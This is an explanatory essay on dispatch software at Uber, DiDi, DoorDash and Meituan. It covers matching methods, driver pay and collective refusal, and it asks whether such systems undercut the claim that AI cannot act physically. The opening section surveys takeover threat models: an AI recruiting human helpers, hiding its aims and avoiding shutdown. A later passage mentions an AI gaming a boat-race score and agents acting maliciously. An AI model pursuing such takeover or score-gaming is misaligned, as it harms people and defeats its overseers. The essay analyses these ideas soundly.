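# Dispatch software in ride-hailing, delivery and warehouses, and the claim that AI cannot act physically

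## The claim that software cannot act physically, and what dispatch software is

Dispatch software assigns physical tasks to people and sends them instructions. Uber's software sends drivers to passengers, DoorDash's sends couriers to restaurants and then to customers, and Amazon's tells warehouse workers which item to pick next. The platform is the company that runs the software and pays or contracts the workers. According to The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO* (2026), hundreds of millions of people worldwide work through digital platforms, in areas like food delivery and car services. Some of them only work online, so the number who are sent to do physical tasks is smaller.

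Dispatch software has no body, but people drive and lift all day following its instructions. This raises questions about pay and working conditions, and it also matters to an argument about AI risk. A common reason for doubting that AI could do great harm is that software has no body, so it can write and calculate but needs someone or something else to lift, drive and build.

### The objection and the short reply

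The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a listener to the podcast Bankless asks him how an AI could use the world's atoms "without an agent operating on its behalf in the physical world". The listener points out that even in Yudkowsky's own doomsday story, the AI needed humans to make the virus.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes a stronger version of the claim in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Georgia Tech's summary, an AI could escape human control only if it had a physical capability, such as robots, to carry out its instructions, and also the power source and infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre alone, according to the summary, has neither and would need human intervention. The general term for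 the missing physical capability is "effector", which means anything that carries out a controller's instructions in the physical world, such as a motor, a robot or a person.

This argument is better than the one about bodies, because pointing out that computers already run valves and traffic lights doesn't refute it. Mueller can grant that software has physical effects and still ask who would mine the copper and repair the robots, and why a society under attack would keep doing either.

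Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion by trying to work out how an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer says the AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going once no people were left to support it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps by accident, so the list doesn't prove that we are safe. But the last two requirements conflict, because an AI that relies on people to do its physical work cannot easily do without them.

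The short reply is that people can carry out physical actions for software. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky writes that AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point, treating a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

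In his answer to the listener, Yudkowsky treats human help as a first stage. He argues that a superintelligent AI would find people "glacially slow" and would want its own machinery, but that getting humans to do things is probably the fastest way to begin. One of the podcast's hosts objected that the later stage depends on technology nobody has. Yudkowsky replied that it depends only on the AI being able to invent the technology. Delivery apps are evidence only about the first stage, so they cannot settle this disagreement.

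The replies lack evidence for the first stage, though. Karnofsky admits that the longer account of how AIs might recruit allies and avoid shutdown is "necessarily speculative", and a reader who finds the idea far-fetched has little reason to change their mind. Dispatch software is the obvious place to look for firmer evidence. It already openly directs people's physical work on a very large scale, and researchers can count how often people follow its instructions. The workers are there for the pay, so the software doesn't depend on blackmail or conspiracy.

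A defender of Mueller can answer that drivers follow the app because a company with bank accounts, contracts and a legal identity pays them, and that an AI working against people would need a company like that or some substitute. That seems right, but it makes the dispute less about whether an AI has a body and more about who pays, who sets the terms and who could withdraw them.

Part of the disagreement is only about what "act" means. *Physical AI* (2026) separates digital agents, which act primarily on informational states, from physical agents, which take a direct part in changing physical states. By that definition dispatch software is clearly digital, because it changes a message on a phone and the driver moves the car. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only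 through human hands". The more reliably people follow the software's instructions, the less reassuring that limit is.

### From a customer's tap to a moving car

Dispatch is one part of algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as the use of software, which may include AI, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did. Those tasks include assigning work and monitoring, rating, paying and disciplining workers. The practice extends well beyond gig work. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, based on a survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, found it in wide use in most of those countries. The *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026*, a treaty from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, defines a digital labour platform partly by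 its use of "automated decision-making systems" to organise or facilitate work.

In *GenMatch*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the ride-hailing industry's standard dispatch pipeline and a newer system that several of them built at the Chinese company DiDi to replace most of that pipeline.

When a passenger requests a car, the order joins a pool. At fixed intervals, the software gathers all waiting orders and available drivers into a batch. Business rules exclude impossible pairs of orders and drivers, such as those where the driver is too far from the pickup point. For each remaining pair, prediction models estimate how likely the driver is to answer, how likely the passenger is to cancel after that, and how likely the driver is to cancel after that. A formula that engineers wrote by hand combines these estimates into a single score for the pair.

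The formula can rank a more distant driver higher because the software predicts how likely each driver is to refuse a request before it sends one. To use invented numbers, if the models give a driver two minutes away a 40% chance of accepting and a driver four minutes away a 90% chance, the second may well score higher.

A matching algorithm then chooses the pairs for the whole batch together. Giving order *i* to driver *j* has a score *w*(*i*, *j*), and *x*(*i*, *j*) equals 1 if the software makes that match and 0 if it does not. The algorithm looks for the values of *x* that maximize the sum of *w*(*i*, *j*) × *x*(*i*, *j*) over all permitted pairs, with no order or driver in more than one match. Each chosen driver's phone then shows the order, and the driver decides whether to accept it and start driving. The trip goes through only if neither side cancels. No step between the tap and the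 driver's decision waits for a person at the company.

Dispatch software has, at least historically, involved less AI than the phrase "AI dispatch" suggests. According to *RideGym* (2026), researchers traditionally treated dispatch as an optimisation problem. Early versions assumed that every request was known in advance and solved for the best assignment of trips to vehicles, and later ones added forecasts of demand. An assignment algorithm of this kind does not learn; it takes the scores it receives and finds the best set of pairs, as a route planner finds the shortest route.

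In the pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, machine learning makes the predictions, while fixed rules and ordinary optimisation handle the other stages. They object that engineers tune each stage separately, so better predictions may not lead to better matches. GenMatch replaces the prediction, scoring and matching stages with one model that learns them jointly from completed trips. DiDi tested it live in five cities outside China, and Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements over the systems they compared it with.

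| Step | Standard pipeline | GenMatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling out impossible pairs | Fixed business rules | Fixed business rules |
| Predicting answers and cancellations | Machine learning | Machine learning |
| Scoring each pair | Formula written by engineers | Machine learning |
| Choosing the matches | Matching algorithm | Machine learning, with a fixed bar on using an order or driver twice |
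| Accepting the trip | The driver | The driver |

Whether dispatch software mostly uses learned or fixed methods matters less than it might seem to the objection that AI has no body. In either case, the driver sees an order on a phone and cannot tell which method chose it. If a matching algorithm that learns nothing can put a car in motion by sending a driver an order, software does not need to be sophisticated to have physical effects this way. For the same reason, a program's ability to direct drivers is not evidence that it can do anything beyond matching.

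Neither version is an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that chooses its own steps toward a goal and acts on them without a person approving each one. GenMatch builds its output one element at a time, as a chatbot builds a sentence, but it can only choose from the permitted pairs in the current batch. An autonomous agent with an email account could try to cut waiting times in other ways, such as recruiting more drivers or writing to city officials about roadworks.

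Such agents mostly lack a standing workforce. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) lists access to real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at before humanity could lose control of it. It also notes recent cases of AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously. Dispatch software has access to real-world systems but almost no freedom in how it uses that access.

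### Four questions to ask of each system

How much we can learn about AI in general from a dispatch system depends mostly on who sets its objective, which tasks it can issue, whether workers can refuse them, and who can stop the system.

The objective is the quantity that engineers build a program to raise or lower, such as total waiting time. According to Georgia Tech's summary, Mueller's position is that people always direct or train AI toward a goal and can reprogram it when it does something wrong. The example is a boat-racing game in which the AI found it could score more points by circling the course than by winning the race. Dispatch software fits this description fairly well. In the standard pipeline, the objective is in a formula that an engineer can edit. In GenMatch, the objective is harder to identify. People at the company still choose which outcomes count, but the model learns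 from records of past trips how to weigh a driver's likely answer or a likely cancellation.

Every dispatch system also has a task menu, the fixed set of task types it can issue. The DiDi system's menu has one entry, which is to pick up a given passenger and complete the trip. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the physical consequences of any AI deployment depend on which actions its interfaces permit and how people constrain them, and a short menu is one of the tightest constraints available. But it restricts only the type of task, not its purpose. A driver who carries a parcel across town learns the address and the fare, but usually not why the parcel is going there.

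In the DiDi case, the driver decides whether to answer, but a system that forecasts refusals can also work around them, so one driver's refusal may do little more than pass the job to the next driver. Drivers who are allowed to refuse may also be unable to afford to. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who approve a machine's decisions offer real protection only if they have the information, competence and time to judge, and a practical ability to say no. A driver looking at an order on a phone may be short of most of these.

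The platform can in principle switch its software off at any moment, which is a large difference from the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario. Sienicki and Sienicki write that, in practice, the people responsible need enough information to recognise that something is wrong, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the system. They add that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

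## Uber: matching drivers to riders

Uber completed 4.1 billion trips between July and September 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US markets regulator. That is about 45 million trips a day, or 500 a second. The count includes meal and grocery deliveries as well as rides.

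Uber (2026) told investors that 9.7 million drivers and couriers a month worked through its app in the last quarter of 2025, and that together they took home more than $24 billion. That is roughly $800 a month each. The average covers countries with very different wages, but it suggests that Uber isn't a full-time job for many of these people. They can often spend an evening doing something else, which limits how much the company can ask of them.

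### Why the nearest car can be the wrong one

While a driver is logged in, their phone sends its location every few seconds. When someone requests a ride, the software finds nearby drivers with the right type of vehicle and estimates how long each would take to arrive. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* says that location is the most important element in matching and that AI is essential for turning straight-line distance into travel time. For example, a driver 300 metres away across a river may be ten minutes from the pickup point.

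Uber also does not match a rider and a driver again if either has given the other a one-star rating. Drivers can set a destination, such as home, and receive trips that lead towards it.

At first, Uber gave each rider the closest available driver as soon as the request came in. Its software now waits a few seconds and matches a batch of requests together, as DiDi's does, to cut the average wait. The table shows why this helps, using invented driving times between two free drivers and two waiting riders.

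| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

Suppose rider 1 requests a ride first. Under the old rule, driver A, who is closest, goes to rider 1, and rider 2 gets driver B. The total wait is 2 + 9 = 11 minutes. If the software considers both riders together, it sends driver B to rider 1 and driver A to rider 2, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7 minutes. Uber's own illustration is nearly the same, with totals of 11 and 8.

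Rider 1 now waits four minutes instead of two, but rider 2 waits six minutes less, so the average wait falls from 5.5 minutes to 3.5. The old rule would also have sent driver A to rider 2 and driver B to rider 1 if rider 2 had tapped first. Batching makes the result depend less on who taps first.

The swap's benefit depends on accurate time estimates. It beats the nearest-car rule as long as driver A reaches rider 2 in under seven minutes. If an unexpected queue at a junction makes that trip eight minutes, the total is 12 minutes and the nearest-car rule would have done better.

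Two riders and two drivers can be paired in two ways, but ten of each can be paired in more than 3.6 million. Finding the best pairing is the same kind of calculation as in DiDi's standard pipeline, except that it minimizes total minutes instead of maximizing a total score. This is a simplification, since Uber says its system reviews many factors.

Uber says its matching technology saves people a total of ten years every day. That is about 316 million seconds, or seven seconds for each of its 45 million daily trips. Uber gives no date for the figure, which covers only rides, while the trip count includes deliveries, so the saving per ride is probably larger. Batching still likely saves well under a minute per ride, much less than in the example.

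### What happens when a driver declines

An offer appears on the driver's phone with a countdown of a few seconds. If the driver declines or lets the time run out, the software matches the request again and offers it to another driver. In the example, driver A sees only the offer to collect rider 2, not that rider 1 was closer or that the plan for both riders depends on the answer.

Because the software can offer a declined trip to other drivers, the number of completed trips is a poor measure of how often drivers accept offers. Suppose each driver accepts with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the software can try *n* drivers before the rider gives up. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If drivers accept half of their offers and the software can try five drivers, the rider gets a car about 97% of the time. If drivers accept 30%, the software needs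 to try ten to reach the same rate.

So a dispatch system can be far more reliable than the people in it. Whether software can get a physical task done depends on the size of the pool as well as how reliably its members follow instructions. Field experiments can measure compliance directly, while trip counts reflect both compliance and pool size.

The formula assumes that drivers refuse independently, but they often don't. A fare that is too low for one driver is usually too low for the next. When fuel prices rise or a storm comes in, many drivers stay home on the same day, and offering the trip to ten people may then be little better than offering it to one.

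### Steering people who can stay at home

Uber mostly has to persuade drivers to take trips by making them attractive enough, whereas a bus company can assign an employee a start time and a route. Uber can't always attract enough drivers this way. In *Uber Earnings*, an analyst's note for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) reports driver shortages outside the United States, partly because of high fuel prices. If the shortages continue, Szumski thinks Uber may have to adopt self-driving cars faster than it would like, which could reduce its profit per trip. Uber expects to have only 700 such cars on its platform by the end of 2026.

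Uber influences drivers' choices mainly through pay. An upfront fare shows drivers what a trip pays before they accept it. Surge pricing raises fares where requests outnumber available drivers, which puts off some riders and attracts drivers from neighbouring areas. Bonuses for completing a set number of trips work over a longer period. A driver who needs two more trips by Sunday night to earn one has a reason to keep driving even if the next two fares are low.

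Uber can also adjust the price of a trip to the individual driver. Binns, Stein and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, quote its chief executive telling investors in early 2024 that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". The software would draw on drivers' preferences and patterns in their behaviour. If a driver had turned down low-paid airport trips for months, for example, that history would help the platform estimate how much it would have to offer for the driver to accept one.

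Riders rate drivers from one to five stars, and Uber's rewards programme, Uber Pro, sorts drivers into status tiers with different perks. If a driver's ratings fall too low, Uber may deactivate the account, which ends the driver's work on the platform. The threat of deactivation is much closer to an order than a bonus is, and European courts have ruled on cases where software played a part in the decision to deactivate.

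Drivers also respond to penalties that may not exist. In a workshop that Binns and colleagues held, one driver described getting no offers for a while, wondering whether two recent refusals were to blame, and concluding, "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". It is unclear whether Uber's software penalizes refusals this way, but the suspicion is enough to influence the driver's next decision.

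### Pay in Britain before and after dynamic pricing

Until 2023 a British driver could work out roughly what a trip would pay. The fare depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 Uber began introducing dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the country. The software now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, using location, time, the chance that either side will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers cannot see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

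*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records that 258 drivers obtained from Uber under data protection law, which gives people in Britain the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, helped gather the records. They cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and usually include what the passenger paid.

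| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver's pay per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Fare left over for Uber per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but before drivers' spending on fuel, insurance and repairs. There are two figures because there is disagreement about what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted time drivers spent logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021.

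Pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition but by only 3% on Uber's. Dividing the tribunal-based pay rate by Uber's gives roughly the share of logged-in time that was paid, which fell from about 60% to about 53%. Most of the 14% fall therefore came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

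This is compatible with Uber's statement that its matching technology is designed to maximise drivers' earning time, because good matching reduces the driving between trips, while the length of the queue depends on how many drivers there are. If a third driver in the earlier example is idling a minute from rider 2, even the old nearest-car rule gives a total wait of 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, which is shorter than the total from the better arrangement of the first two drivers. Uber pays nothing for the third driver's waiting time. A driver in the workshop suspected that passengers credit AI for quick pickups when "there's a lot more drivers out there just sitting around".

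When many drivers are idle, the platform can easily reassign a refused trip, while the driver who refused it loses income. Binns and colleagues argue that drivers become reluctant to turn down even badly paid trips when they know that others are waiting to take them.

Uber has said that its take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, has been stable for many years, and the mean supports that. But the rate varied widely between trips. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to keep a larger share of the more expensive fares. The 38% rise in the last row of the table compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. Binns and colleagues don't say that they adjusted it for inflation, which was high in Britain in those years, so the real increase may be much smaller.

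Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Those whose pay held up tended to have somewhat higher acceptance rates. Accepting more offers may have raised their pay, or they may have accepted more because they got better offers.

The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker than its other claims. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and tested how well they predicted pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 means the model is less accurate than guessing the average every time. Models trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, which looks like a complete change in the rules for setting pay.

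But models trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on that same year, and those trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024. If dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless, these models should have failed too. The 2022 data may be part of the explanation, since one of the fare fields in Uber's records changed meaning that February. By 2024, models trained on the previous year were back up to 0.89. Drivers probably did have to relearn what a trip pays, but the evidence for a lasting loss of predictability is weak.

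The study covered only 258 of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. Those 258 had signed up with a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting from the effects of other changes at the time, such as in the number of drivers on the road. The study is good evidence that these drivers' pay got worse, but it is much less clear how much of this the new pricing caused.

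### Do drivers question their instructions?

Uber handles 45 million trips a day, and its drivers have some choice in how they respond to the software. Lindsey Cameron, a Wharton professor who studies ride-hail drivers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a small choice, such as whether to take a ride or move to a busier area. The choices are real, and Cameron thinks they lead drivers to comply with the rules willingly, which she calls consent.

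Some of the drivers Cameron describes follow every suggestion, hoping it will benefit them. Others try to manipulate the app by switching it off and on, or by declining several rides in a row to push up surge prices. Cameron argues that both groups end up serving the company, because drivers who feel in control stay online. Most people she talks to enjoy the work, or at least prefer it to their alternatives.

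One driver in the British workshop had a worse experience of the same mechanism. The driver complained to Uber about its cut of a fare, and recalled the answer as "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". Uber was treating a tap made within a few seconds as agreement to terms that the driver couldn't see.

Cameron's account of why drivers keep working is persuasive but hard to test. If accepting and declining a ride both produce consent, almost nothing a driver does while logged in could count against the theory. Evidence against it would have to come from drivers leaving or from refusals that harm the platform.

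There is some evidence of both. The shortages that Szumski reports are one case, although a driver who can't afford fuel isn't really rebelling. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) collects other cases from earlier research. Drivers have logged off together to trigger surge pricing. Schröder and colleagues found unusual driver shortages at 137 locations around the world and traced them to dynamic pricing.

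The pricing rule is supposed to steer drivers, but they can use it to raise fares by logging off together. This works because the software cannot distinguish a driver who has gone home from one who is sitting in the car with the app closed. Suppose twenty drivers are waiting at an airport when a flight lands. If one logs off, the price hardly moves, but if fifteen do, the software registers a shortage and raises the fare. The fifteen then log back in to collect it.

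Researchers have looked for pricing rules that remove this temptation. Yu and colleagues, also in Wang and Fielbaum's review, show mathematically that logging off at low prices and returning for the surge can become a stable habit, because no driver gains by giving it up alone. A minimum price ends the habit. Garg and Nazerzadeh study a related problem, drivers being selective about trips when the surge multiplies the whole fare. A long trip keeps paying the higher rate after the surge has ended, so drivers have a reason to hold out for one. Garg and Nazerzadeh propose a different formula that removes this reason. All of these researchers assume that drivers calculate what they will earn, and try to make compliance the most profitable choice.

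Wang and Fielbaum simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each run by a language model told to maximise its own income. The simulated platform offered idle drivers money to move to another zone. Drivers declined about 80% of these offers when they didn't know the platform's rules, and about 25% when they could read the rules in plain language. This suggests that some refusals come from ignorance of the rules and would disappear if platforms explained them, though the experiment doesn't measure how often human drivers refuse.

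The simulation also showed that obedience can reduce efficiency. When the platform planned its moves from a forecast of demand, driver income, platform profit and the share of passengers served were all about 10% to 12% higher with self-interested drivers who knew the rules than with perfectly obedient ones. The self-interested drivers were apparently correcting the software's mistakes by turning down some of the offers.

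Drivers often question the instructions they receive. Rao and colleagues, cited by Wang and Fielbaum, analysed more than a million posts from driver forums and found that drivers most want to know the rules on pricing, promotions, routing and dispatch. These questions are about whether a trip is worth taking and whether the platform is fair, not about what the trip is for.

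## DoorDash and Meituan: offers, routes and delivery deadlines

Meals are harder to dispatch than passengers, because the food may not be ready when the courier arrives. The courier then wastes time waiting at the restaurant, but if the courier comes too late, the food gets cold. So the software has to predict preparation times as well as travel times.

The American delivery platform DoorDash completed 993 million orders between July and September 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *DoorDash net income gains 91% to $466m in a record quarter*. That is about 10.8 million orders a day. Part of the growth came from Deliveroo, a British company that DoorDash bought in October 2025.

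According to DoorDash's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), over 9 million people delivered at least one order in 2025 and together earned more than $20 billion. That is an average of roughly $2,200 each, so delivery was probably a side job for most of them. In Minnesota, the average courier spent less than three hours a week on deliveries, according to DoorDash's *Minnesota Overview* (2023).

### From the kitchen to the offer

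*Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) follows a single order through DeepRed, DoorDash's dispatch software. The software first lists the couriers who could take the order, including some who are about to finish another delivery. It also looks for other orders that a courier could carry with it, such as one from the same restaurant. Each combination of a courier and one or more orders is a possible offer.

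Machine learning models then predict how each possible offer would turn out. One model estimates when the food will be ready. Others estimate driving times and smaller delays, such as parking, collecting the food and returning to the vehicle. Some of these estimates are very simple, such as the average time couriers needed to park at a restaurant over the past month. Another model estimates how likely the courier is to accept. If it is raining and many couriers use motorbikes, DoorDash expects more refusals.

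The last stage chooses among the possible offers using a score that balances the courier's time against the speed of the delivery. DoorDash used to match one order to one courier, in batches as Uber does. *Next-Generation Optimization for Dasher Dispatch at DoorDash* (Jin, 2020) describes the switch to a method that can put several orders into one route. The software runs this calculation several times a minute, separately for each region.

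The calculation is like DiDi's, except that it scores each pairing of a courier with a whole route instead of a single order. Allowing several orders per route makes the problem much larger. With ten orders waiting, each courier could take any of 10 single orders, 45 pairs or 120 groups of three.

Suppose two customers order from the same restaurant. Each lives ten minutes' drive from it, and they live four minutes from each other. Two couriers would drive for 20 minutes in total, and each customer would wait ten minutes once the food had left the restaurant. One courier carrying both meals would drive for 14 minutes, and the second customer would wait 14. Combining the orders therefore saves six minutes of courier time but makes one customer wait four minutes longer. The software uses a scoring formula to choose whether to combine them. DoorDash's engineers designed the formula, although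 software tunes some of its settings. The formula also penalises long routes, because each extra leg adds its own prediction error.

Sometimes it is better for the software to delay an offer. If the food needs ten more minutes and the nearest courier is four minutes away, a courier sent immediately would wait six minutes at the restaurant. A better-placed courier may also become free in the meantime. If the courier declines the offer, the software looks for someone else, as Uber's does.

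DoorDash also offers extra pay at busy times and places. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes a newer program that sets this extra pay together with the share of orders that couriers carry in combination. For each of nearly half a million units, each an area at a particular time, the program chooses a pay level *i* and a combining level *j*. It minimises the sum of *w*(*u*) × *D*(*u*, *i*, *j*) over all units *u*, where *w* is the number of orders and *D* is the predicted delivery time, while keeping total costs within a budget. DoorDash uses delivery time as a stand-in for how much customers will order in the long run, and the program counts couriers' pay as a cost.

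The effect of extra pay on delivery times is hard to learn from ordinary records, because DoorDash raises pay when couriers are scarce, which is also when deliveries are slow. A model trained on those records would estimate that higher pay makes deliveries slower. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment that gave some couriers a dollar more in extra pay and others a dollar less, using the cuts to fund the raises.

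### What a courier sees, and what refusing costs

Feng and colleagues call the choice of a courier an "assignment", but note in a footnote that the term is a misnomer because couriers can decline any offer. According to DoorDash's platform access policy, an offer shows the type of task, the pickup and drop-off locations, the estimated time and the minimum pay. The task is usually a delivery, though DoorDash has also paid couriers to close the doors of robotaxis. The policy's list does not include how many other couriers have already refused the order, or whether it would pay more in ten minutes.

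The policy sets a minimum completion rate, which is the share of accepted orders that a courier delivers. Couriers who fall below it may lose their accounts. The policy also defines the acceptance rate but sets no minimum for it.

A low acceptance rate can still reduce a courier's earnings. DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* describes a trial rating out of 100, with up to 25 points for acceptance rate, 35 for completion, 30 for being on time and 10 for customer ratings. Couriers need 60 points for Silver status, 65 for Gold and 75 for Platinum. According to DoorDash's help page *Overall Dasher Rating*, these tiers can bring priority for high-paying orders, and Platinum couriers get priority on all offers.

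If acceptance points rise in proportion to the acceptance rate, a courier who accepts one offer in five gets 5 of the 25 points and needs 70 of the remaining 75 to reach Platinum. That courier can make very few late deliveries and still qualify. A courier who breaks no rules but declines bad offers may therefore see fewer good ones later.

### Declining together

Couriers have the right to refuse offers, and some have tried to do so collectively. In 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on #DeclineNow, a Facebook group of about 40,000 members whose organisers urged couriers to turn down any offer below $7. They reasoned that if enough couriers refused, DoorDash would have to pay more to get the orders delivered.

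Refusing low offers could raise pay in principle, because DoorDash says in its annual report that pay may depend on a task's time, distance and desirability. But a boycott needs a large share of the couriers in one place to take part. In the Uber example, drivers accepted half of their offers, so the software had a 97% chance of finding a taker within five tries. If a tenth of the couriers in a similar pool refuse every low-paying offer, the chance is still about 95%. If half of them do, it falls to 76%. Forty thousand people spread across a continent would rarely make up half the couriers in one neighbourhood.

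The organisers said that selective declining raised their own earnings, which may well be true but is weak evidence that DoorDash raised its offers. The software predicts which workers will accept which orders, so it may have sent the low-paying ones to other people. A good test would compare pay for similar orders in areas with many members and areas with few, before and after the group grew.

### China's shrinking time limits

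Meituan and Ele.me have long been the main delivery platforms in China, where most couriers ride electric scooters. Ele.me belongs to Alibaba and now operates as Taobao Flash Sale. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (Meng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 150 million orders a day for Meituan in July 2025, about fourteen times DoorDash's current average. China has more than 10 million delivery riders, according to *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

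DoorDash couriers also have to be on time, but for years Chinese riders worked against a countdown and were fined if they were late. A late delivery could cost a rider tens of yuan, according to *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), a report on the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网.

The best-known account of these deadlines is "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", which the Chinese magazine Renwu published in September 2020 after months of reporting. A manager at a Meituan delivery station told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was one hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders described running red lights and riding against traffic to meet the deadlines. Some said the app's navigation had sent them the wrong way along a road.

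Renwu also collected injury figures from the police. In Shanghai, traffic accidents killed or injured a delivery rider every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, police recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by riders over seven months of 2018, along with 196 accidents and 155 deaths and injuries, or about five casualties a week.

These figures show that the work was dangerous, but not how much of the danger came from the deadlines. The number of riders was growing quickly in those years, so casualties would probably have risen even with generous time limits. Comparing injuries per million deliveries in the same city before and after a cut in the time limit would give much better evidence.

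### How a program can learn to demand dangerous speed

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who studies delivery riders, gave Renwu an explanation for the shrinking limits. Riders who fear fines speed up. Software trained on their faster trips then shortens the limit, and the riders have to speed up again.

An invented example shows when this happens. Suppose a program sets each new limit at the recent average delivery time plus 10%. Riders are paid per order and fear being late, so on average they finish in 85% of the time allowed. The next limit is then 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times the old one. After five rounds, a limit of 60 minutes falls to about 43, even though the roads are no faster and nobody at the company chose that limit.

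More generally, if the margin is *m* and riders use a fraction *c* of the time allowed, each round multiplies the limit by (1 + *m*) × *c*. The limit shrinks whenever this product is below 1. Once riders can't or won't go any faster, *c* rises as the limit shrinks, until the product reaches 1 and the limit stops shrinking. With a 10% margin, that happens when riders use about 91% of the time allowed. The calculation doesn't ensure that riders can meet the final limit at a safe speed.

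DoorDash's engineers had the same underlying problem with extra pay. The record of a 25-minute trip doesn't include the reason it took that long. If the rider ran three red lights, the program still counts the trip as evidence that 25 minutes is enough. Feng and colleagues could solve their version of the problem with an experiment on pay, but no platform could ethically run an experiment on running red lights. It would have to record what riders do at junctions instead.

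Renwu reported that the time limits fell and that riders broke traffic rules to meet them. Xinhua, which has little reason to embarrass China's largest platforms, acknowledges in *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) that the countdown may lead some riders to speed or run red lights. Delivery platforms also train their models on recent trips. Weinstein writes that DoorDash does so continuously to keep its predictions accurate, though nothing in DoorDash's engineering posts suggests that its time limits have tightened as a result.

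The link between these facts is an inference. Sun was describing Meituan's and Ele.me's software from the outside, and there are other ways to explain the shorter limits. The two companies were competing on speed. Better routing and a denser supply of riders can also shorten deliveries without anyone riding faster. And the station manager told Renwu that the cuts arrived as notices from Meituan, which suggests that people at the company set the maximum times. My guess would be—

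and it is only a guess—that the loop mattered more for the estimates on individual orders than for the maximum times.

Even if the loop worked as Sun described, people chose part of it. Managers decided to fine riders for lateness and pay them by the order, though perhaps nobody wanted them to run red lights. Those decisions give riders their reason to finish early, and a company can reverse them without changing its prediction models.

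### What the platforms and regulators changed

Soon after the Renwu article appeared, Ele.me announced a button for customers willing to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. Critics objected that Ele.me's button asked customers to solve a problem the company had created.

In July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to relax their time limits and to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. That September Meituan published its method for setting delivery times, which calculates four estimates for each order and gives the rider the longest. This should weaken the loop in which reckless trips lead to shorter limits, because a model trained on those trips no longer sets the limit alone. The method would help less if the other three estimates also came from past trips.

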